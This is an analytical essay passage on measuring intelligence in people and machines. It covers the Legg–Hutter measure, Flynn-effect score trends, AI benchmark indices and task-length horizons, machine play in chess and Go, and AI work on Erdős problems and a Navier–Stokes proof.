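The limits so far apply to particular tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure of intelligence in general, with a highest possible score:

score of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An agent is anything that observes and acts. An environment is a world with a rule for giving rewards, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^−K, so simpler ones count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

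Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score by design. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities, then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the hypotheses. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward. AIXI still has to learn from experience, but averaged over all the environments it considers, no agent learns from less data.

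Nobody can build AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, including those that might run forever, and Turing's result means no general method can do this. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the resources that brute-force versions need grow very rapidly with each equal gain.

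Genewein and colleagues conclude that intelligence lies on a continuum that extends far beyond human level, with AIXI at its upper end. They also find some theoretical support for the idea that today's methods could be extended to superintelligence, because training a large model to predict text resembles part of what AIXI does. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

The measure shows that there is an upper bound, but not how far below it people are. It averages over all computable worlds, most of them nothing like ours, so a machine could gain points in worlds that nobody cares about. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with an unfortunate choice of language, AIXI can behave very badly, for instance by never exploring. The stronger reasons Genewein and colleagues give for expecting machines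 to pass people are practical, such as machines' speed, memory and ability to be copied.

### Are some truths closed to people?

If machines had only those advantages, they might do the same kind of thinking as people, but more of it. The philosopher Colin McGinn gives a reason to expect a deeper difference. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys are closed to electrons in this sense. McGinn thinks people are closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness. He argues that we can't get the concept that connects the two from introspection, which shows us only consciousness, or from studying the brain, which shows us only tissue, though a different kind of mind might have it.

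The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything a superior mind can. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can follow the same steps. If a superior mind's thinking is also a kind of program, he argues, a machine could exceed people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools.

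The argument's weak point is the assumption that anyone who can follow a program can understand it. Someone could work through a chess program by hand for years, play superb moves, and never learn why they were good. However, Deutsch bases his case on people's ability to invent and criticise new concepts, not on blind calculation. He thinks this ability has no limit and is either universal or absent. He also objects that "our minds can't grasp it" doesn't explain why a problem is unsolved, because it could be said equally well of any unsolved problem.

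History gives Deutsch some support. Our ancestors never needed to understand curved space-time, yet physics students now learn about it. But people could only have learned concepts that were within their reach, so these successes can't show that no concept is out of reach. Nobody has found a way to test which side is right.

In practice, a large enough difference in memory can look like a difference in kind of intelligence, even if in principle it is not one. People can hold only about four items in mind at once. An explanation might have 10,000 parts that all affect one another, so that it can't be understood piece by piece. A person could check every part without ever seeing how the whole works, while a machine with enough working memory could consider all the parts together.

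### How far speed and memory would go

A program as able as a human scientist but 1,000 times as fast would do a 40-year career's worth of thinking in about two weeks. Genewein and colleagues propose a test for superintelligence based on the work of 20,000 experts over ten years, which adds up to 200,000 years of work. Two hundred copies of the program would do that much work in one year. This comparison leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments and assumes that the work can be divided.

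Genewein and colleagues suggest running millions or billions of human-level programs at much higher speeds, and say it is hard to argue that the result would not be superintelligent. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for ten years, ten billion copies could run for every one today. For problems that mainly require thinking, they are probably right that quantity would be enough. But a thousandfold increase in speed would let an exact search for the shortest route handle only about ten more towns, and would barely extend the range of a weather forecast limited by its measurements.

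Running a mind faster also doesn't give it abilities it lacks. The writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Deutsch would say it wouldn't, because dogs don't create explanations, but he would see no such barrier for a fast human mind. If McGinn is right, a fast copy of a human mind would get stuck on the same questions as people, only sooner, and going further would take a machine that forms concepts differently.

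## Test scores of people and machines over time

Tests show how the abilities of people and machines have changed, and for people the record goes back more than a century. No test can yet show whether a faster machine would only get stuck sooner.

### A century of rising scores

An intelligence test score compares a person with a large sample of people who took the same test. The test's publisher sets the sample's average at 100 and spaces the other scores so that about two-thirds fall between 85 and 115. Every decade or two, the publisher repeats this with a new sample. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that people who took both an old and a new edition usually scored higher on the old one, which compared them with an earlier generation. Average performance had been rising for decades, a trend psychologists now call the Flynn effect.

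In 2014 Lisa Trahan and colleagues pooled 285 studies and found a gain of 2.3 IQ points a decade. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined studies of almost 4 million people in 31 countries and found a gain of 2.8. In their analysis, scores for solving unfamiliar problems rose about twice as fast as scores for learned knowledge such as vocabulary. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, says meta-analyses show gains of about three points a decade, but notes that the gains sped up and slowed down. The gains also varied by country and by ability, and *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* (Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann, 2010) calls this pattern erratic.

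Researchers have proposed many causes, including longer schooling, better nutrition, less disease, less lead in children's blood, smaller families and more practice with tests. *It Runs in the Family* reports that none of the models built on such causes fully explains the pattern. Most of these causes can raise scores only so far. Once nearly all children are well fed and stay in school until 18, better food and more schooling can add little.

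In Denmark, test scores rose most among low scorers between the 1950s and the 1980s, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. If that holds elsewhere, the people most likely to become scientists improved less than average.

### The reversal

Scores have since fallen in several countries. The Danish study cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. It also cites a later synthesis that found declines in 13 countries on four continents. Some researchers blamed the fall on less able parents having more children, and others on immigration.

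The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested these explanations in 2018 with the conscription records of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell by roughly seven points per generation. Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers and found that, during the decline, younger brothers scored lower than older ones. A change in the mix of families alone would have left brothers with about the same scores, but the differences within families were large enough to account for the whole decline. The earlier rise also appeared within families, so both trends must have come from something that changed between one brother's childhood and the next, such as schooling, leisure or the way young men approach a test.

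This is strong evidence against the explanations based on births and immigration, at least for Norway, but it doesn't identify the cause. Other researchers suspect that the decline comes from the test itself. Norwegian conscripts' scores fell most in arithmetic and vocabulary, and the Nordic review cites a study that links this to calculators and to words that have gone out of use. A young man who has never needed long division may score lower on the test without reasoning any worse.

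The American results are mixed. Scores rose about three points a decade for most of a century, but *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* finds a gain of little more than one point a decade between the two latest editions of the main adult test. In 2023 Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues reported on nearly 400,000 Americans who had taken an online test between 2006 and 2018. Over that period, scores fell in verbal reasoning and in completing patterns and number series, but rose in mentally rotating shapes.

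### How far the human baseline moves

There is good reason to doubt that the scores track intelligence closely. If scores rose three points a decade, an average person of the 1920s would score about 70 by today's standards, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn himself thought this absurd, and concluded that people had become better at the kind of abstract thinking the tests require.

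If general ability had risen, scores should have risen most on the subtests that best reflect it. *To g or Not to g?* looked for this pattern in the scores of 1,187 American children between 1957 and 1999 and did not find it. Scores rose more than expected on puzzles with shapes and pictures, and less than expected on verbal subtests. The gains in a small group of Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers were just as uneven. According to *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, scores for verbal fluency rose by about 0.3 points a year between 1992 and 2016, while scores for verbal analogies fell by the same amount.

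Even if every point gained reflected a real gain in ability, the change would be small. A gain of three points puts the average person ahead of about 58% of the previous decade's population, instead of 50%. In several rich countries, scores are now flat or falling. For forecasts of a decade or two, we can treat unaided human ability as fixed. But what people can do with their tools changes, and it will change faster if those tools include AI.

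### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark tests AI models on a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks last only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than three dozen of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive an ECI score.

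Most models have taken different tests, so Epoch can't simply average their results. In Epoch AI's method, each model has one capability and each benchmark has one difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should get half the points. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the results at once. If one model has taken benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has taken benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 puts both models on one scale.

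Epoch AI chose the size of a point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to the data site Globaia. Only the difference between two models' scores has meaning, so a model with 160 points is not 7% more capable than one with 150. The table shows models that set or matched the record. Most of it comes from Epoch AI's data, and the last score comes from a later Epoch estimate.

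| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The slower rate is less certain because Epoch has little good data from before 2023.

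In the two years since that acceleration, the index's record has risen at a nearly constant pace. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch's estimate for Claude Fable 5 could be off by about three points either way, so a change in pace that began in the last few months wouldn't show yet.

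### How long a task a machine can finish

METR's time horizons have a more natural unit, the working time of a skilled person. METR times people on a set of software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to the models. It then fits a logistic curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

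When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes. They thought the seven-month doubling time might have shortened since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, and they depend on the period and the tasks. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from one working week (40 hours) to one working year (2,000 hours).

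| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 3.3 years |
| Revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 2.0 years |
| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.4 years |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.7 years |

The two middle rows come from the revision METR (2026) published in January. METR warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. The 89-day figure also covers only about two years, so a few unusually good models could have shortened it.

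In May 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos a horizon of at least 16 hours and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so measuring it requires tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set.

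*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The rise from 110 minutes in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, to 40 hours in September 2026 implies a roughly similar rate of one doubling every 3.7 months, though the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

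Most of these tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, using less reliable data. Horizons were growing there too. But they were tens of times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software, and they grew much more slowly for self-driving cars.

### Tests that ran out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When it opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the software company Vellum, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 with 73.2%. Epoch had corrected the set in June 2026 and cut it to 43 problems, so Astra's score means it missed one. Because of those changes, its score isn't strictly comparable with the 5% from 2025.

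The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. In the first version, released in 2019, the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% in early 2026. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. People can solve all of them, while the best model at first scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the test's standard conditions and 99.9% with extra software, designed by OpenAI, that helped it manage its notes. Models therefore took more than six years to approach a perfect score on the first version, but only six months on the third if the extra software is allowed.

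Part of the apparent sharp speedup in this sequence comes from how people design tests. Someone who wants a useful benchmark picks problems just too hard for current models, and slightly better models will solve those problems next.

### The same progress in three units

The table shows how much the apparent rate of progress depends on the unit. It assumes that the ECI rises by 15 points a year. The third column is for an invented test on which each added point multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The last column uses the rule of thumb in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon (he applies it to the horizon at 80% success).

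| Month | ECI | Score on the invented test | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 0.1% | 1 hour |
| 4 | 145 | 0.7% | 2 hours |
| 8 | 150 | 5% | 4 hours |
| 12 | 155 | 29% | 8 hours |
| 16 | 160 | 75% | 16 hours |
| 20 | 165 | 96% | 32 hours |

All three columns describe the same models. The index rises in a straight line, the test score follows an S-curve, and task length grows exponentially. Someone who watched only the test score would see almost no change for eight months, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, although the models improved just as much in every period. Exponential growth in task length and a straight line on the index can therefore both describe the same progress in AI.

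Neither measures real intelligence, so we can't choose between them on that basis. An AI system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a model in which an AI system has a fixed chance of a fatal error for every hour of the task. With a 1% chance per hour, it completes a 69-hour task half the time, so its horizon is 69 hours. Halving the chance to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 138 hours. In this model, horizons grow exponentially when the error rate falls by a steady percentage, and a machine that made no fatal errors would have an infinite horizon even if it never had an idea beyond human reach.

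Tests written and checked by people also have a ceiling near what people can do. A perfect score on FrontierMath shows that a model can solve problems whose answers mathematicians already know, but not how well it does on unsolved problems.

### Easily checked tasks and other work

Naam, who writes about technology, argues that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to calculate the longest real research task that a model can complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The lengths estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

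Some of the gap arises because METR timed skilled people who didn't know the project, and an expert who does may be up to ten times as fast. Real tasks also come with vague instructions and no automatic check.

The gap is smaller at a success rate of 50%. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents (AI systems that work on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts the 50% horizon at roughly two and a half hours. If METR's estimate of a working week also assumes 50% success, the benchmark overstates the horizon by a factor of about 16, rather than 33.

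Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones, so the horizon at a 23% success rate at least doubled in seven months. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

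I think Naam is right about the level but less clearly right about the trend. Real tasks vary more than test tasks, so even a strong model will fail some short ones, which keeps the 80% horizon low. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users.

Machines are weakest at tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, this is because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when success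 is vague or takes years to confirm. Success is also hard to judge in choosing a research direction, which a system would have to do well to outperform large groups of experts, as the definition of superintelligence requires.

### A possible second acceleration

The steady line on Epoch's index includes only released models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used results from unreleased ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the earlier period. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

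The public data show some of this. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best score rose by 14 points a year between June 2024 and November 2025, and then by 23 points a year until June 2026. But much of that was catching up with Google, whose best model was three points ahead of Anthropic's in November 2025. By June 2026 Anthropic was in the lead. The overall record kept rising at nearly the same rate. In his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos instead of a faster rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

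Outsiders can't check that, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs explain much of it.

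I think the doubling is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is real and other companies share it, the record on Epoch's index should rise by nearly 30 points in the following year instead of 15, a difference that would be easy to see.

### What the progress costs

Developers have achieved this progress with exponentially growing inputs. Genewein and colleagues get their estimate of a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute by multiplying three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on computing grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10.

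Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI finds that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms multiply that growth by about three, and improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, multiply it by about three again, for a total of more than 30-fold a year. The figure for later improvements is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

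Ord sees diminishing returns in such figures. His 2025 essay *The Scaling Paradox* points to the scaling laws that developers use to plan training runs. In an influential version, a language model's error in predicting the next word is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Halving the error then takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. The results look smooth and impressive on a chart only because its horizontal axis obscures how quickly the required computing power grows.

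The argument also depends on the unit. A tenfold rise in effective compute has recently come with about 14 more ECI points, so multiplying the input only adds points to the index. By Naam's rule, however, a 14-point gain corresponds to models completing tasks about seven times as long. That would be a mildly diminishing return on ten times the input, though the return would diminish more sharply if the inputs really grew 30-fold. Halving a prediction error may also be worth far more than it sounds, if the remaining errors determine whether a fluent answer is correct.

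Ord's case is stronger when cost is measured in money. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a project that costs $10 billion today would cost about $95 trillion in ten years, not far below the world's yearly output, so that growth has to slow well before then.

The usual reply is that a given capability quickly becomes cheap. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between 5-fold and 13-fold a year. Even at a fourfold annual fall, computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. This is a good reason to doubt that advanced AI will remain rare and expensive, but it is weaker evidence of how capable the best models will become, since making today's model cheaper doesn't make it more capable.

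But the same savings also help at the frontier, because a fixed budget buys a larger effective training run every year. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates above, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. If each doubling of effective compute still added as many points as before, the ECI would gain about 9 points a year instead of 14. That is about a third slower, but still slightly faster than before April 2024.

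This calculation is weakest on algorithms, because researchers find better ones partly by running experiments, and both the number of researchers and the computing they use have grown along with the spending. If algorithms stopped improving as well, hardware alone would add only about 2 points a year.

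## Machines against human experts in games, mathematics and science

A direct contest can sometimes show how far a machine has surpassed people, which a test written by people can't. The longest record of such contests comes from board games. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997. For a few years the best players could still draw matches against programs. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, 5.5–0.5. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, and no world champion has played a serious match against a program on equal terms since.

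### What a rating lead means

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the stronger player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the lead in rating points. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had. The best programs are rated around 3,600 on the lists that enthusiasts compile. With a lead of about 750 points, the formula gives the program an expected score of 98.7%. In 100 games Carlsen would score about 1.3 points, perhaps by drawing two or three games and losing the rest. He would have the same lead over a good club player rated about 2,130. This estimate is rough because programs earn their ratings almost entirely by playing one another.

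The program's expected score can't exceed 100%, so games against people soon stop showing how much it has improved. Doubling its lead from 750 to 1,500 points would raise its expected score only from 98.7% to 99.98%.

Each doubling of computing power raised chess ratings by a constant amount at best. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson had copies of his program Belle play each other at different search depths. Looking one half-move further ahead added roughly 200 points, and less at the greatest depths. Each extra half-move took five or six times as much computing, so a doubling was worth about 80 points. At that rate, a 750-point lead takes nine or ten doublings, or several hundred times as much computing. Better programs mattered about as much as faster chips. In 2020 Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, would have matched Kasparov on an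 ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

The lead may now be close to its maximum, because chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose today's best program would draw 98% of its games against a perfect player and lose the rest. The perfect player would score 51%, which is a lead of about 7 rating points. Nobody knows the true percentage, but the best programs already draw so often that computer tournaments start them from lopsided positions. A machine far more intelligent than Stockfish might therefore be hardly any better at chess.

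Go leaves more room for improvement than chess, partly because its usual scoring rules out draws. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind rated that version 3,739 on its own scale. By October 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was rated 5,185 and had beaten it 100–0. That is a gain of about 1,450 points in nineteen months. After Deep Blue, chess programs took almost three decades to gain half as many. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from looking ahead during the game. When it simply played its neural network's first choice of move, it was rated only 3,055.

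Go players also measure differences in skill by the number of extra stones a weaker player needs at the start for an even game, which is a more natural unit than points. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, and still won. Professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them three or four. If they were right, machines had closed at least half the gap between the best human players and perfect play.

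Go programs still had a serious blind spot. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs. It won more than 97% of its games by causing KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. A machine with a very high rating against ordinary opponents can still lose to someone who studies its mistakes.

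Board games suit machines unusually well. The rules are complete, the result is exact, and nobody has to decide what the goal is or whether it is worth achieving. A program can also practise against itself without waiting for anyone. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million practice games in 40 days, while a professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

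Mathematics has some of the same advantages as games. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But proofs are much harder to find than legal chess moves, and the rules don't specify which theorems are worth proving.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems of very uneven difficulty. Some early claims that AI had solved Erdős problems were wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found the solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, did not know about.

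Bloom later helped build a fairer test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none.

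They then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The table shows the results of all its attempts.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

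Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run, which cost about $20,000, and five in all its attempts, which together cost more than $220,000. Most of the problems remained unsolved after repeated attempts. If Astra had had even a 2% chance of success in each of the 172 failed attempts, it would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one more problem.

Erdős posed problem 1 in 1931. It asks about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, and the largest of the first n is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets of n numbers whose largest was only about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed percentage. Astra proved that it can fall below any percentage if the set is large enough. Bloom could follow the argument and restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which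 he found more natural. The disproof of problem 74 uses only elementary methods. In both cases Astra seems to have found something that people had missed, and people could understand both arguments.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model, which suggests that a better model solved problems that further attempts by Astra could not.

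Unlike chess results, these scores can't measure a lead over people. Bloom chose problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, so people start with a score of zero. He could equally have chosen from the more than 500 Erdős problems on his site that had already been solved, mostly by people. A project called First Proof came closer to a direct contest by using ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. By Adamczewski and Bloom's account, four AI systems tried them in the second round, and referees accepted at least one solution to seven of the ten. Machines now solve some problems that people can't but fail at others that people can, whereas in chess they are better in every way that affects the result.

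The test may also underestimate the machines, because a model could find a correct proof but run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another well-known Erdős conjecture in 18 pages, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The Lean version was longer because it had to prove from scratch an earlier theorem that the 18-page version could cite.

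### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and people had solved only one of them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

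In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it. The prize rules allow this, but it remains open whether a fluid can break down without any outside force. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how the argument works:

1. A swirling flow shrinks towards a point while its speed grows without limit. This flow doesn't quite satisfy the equations, because some of the momentum it would need is missing.
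2. Small, rapid oscillations fill the gap. Their effects on speed average out, but together they carry momentum from one part of the fluid to another.
3. The oscillations introduce new errors, which further corrections make smaller and smaller. What remains is a force that stays smooth even at the moment of breakdown.

OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof with the 166-page manuscript. Lean checks definitively whether each step follows, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes of earlier OpenAI results. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it because the text was so hard to read (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

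That has begun to change. Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, claim no original contribution, but they reorganised the proof and needed fewer steps to correct the pressure. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) built on it in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*. Their result is that a change in the outside force that is arbitrarily small, by one measure of size, can make a smooth flow break down by a chosen time. These papers are recent and could also contain mistakes, but both groups had to work through the construction in detail, so the papers are better evidence of understanding than the statements in September were.

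It is less clear how far ahead of people the system was. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort used up to 10,000 AI agents at once, took about 88 hours, and cost millions of dollars in computing. That is at most 880,000 hours of agents' time, or 440 working years for one person. OpenAI tried the system on all six unsolved Millennium problems, and it solved only Navier-Stokes. Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal for related work, told NPR that mathematicians all expected that problem to be solved next.

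Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also close, having worked on closely related problems for nearly a year using AI tools from both companies. Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after it had received information about their work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see that work before the pair released it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If the pair would have finished within a year or so, the machine was months ahead of them on this problem, although it did the work in four days.

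### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. If each group settled one problem, the success rate was about 9%. An average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof did.

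According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, none of the papers solves any of the five remaining Millennium problems. One claims to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

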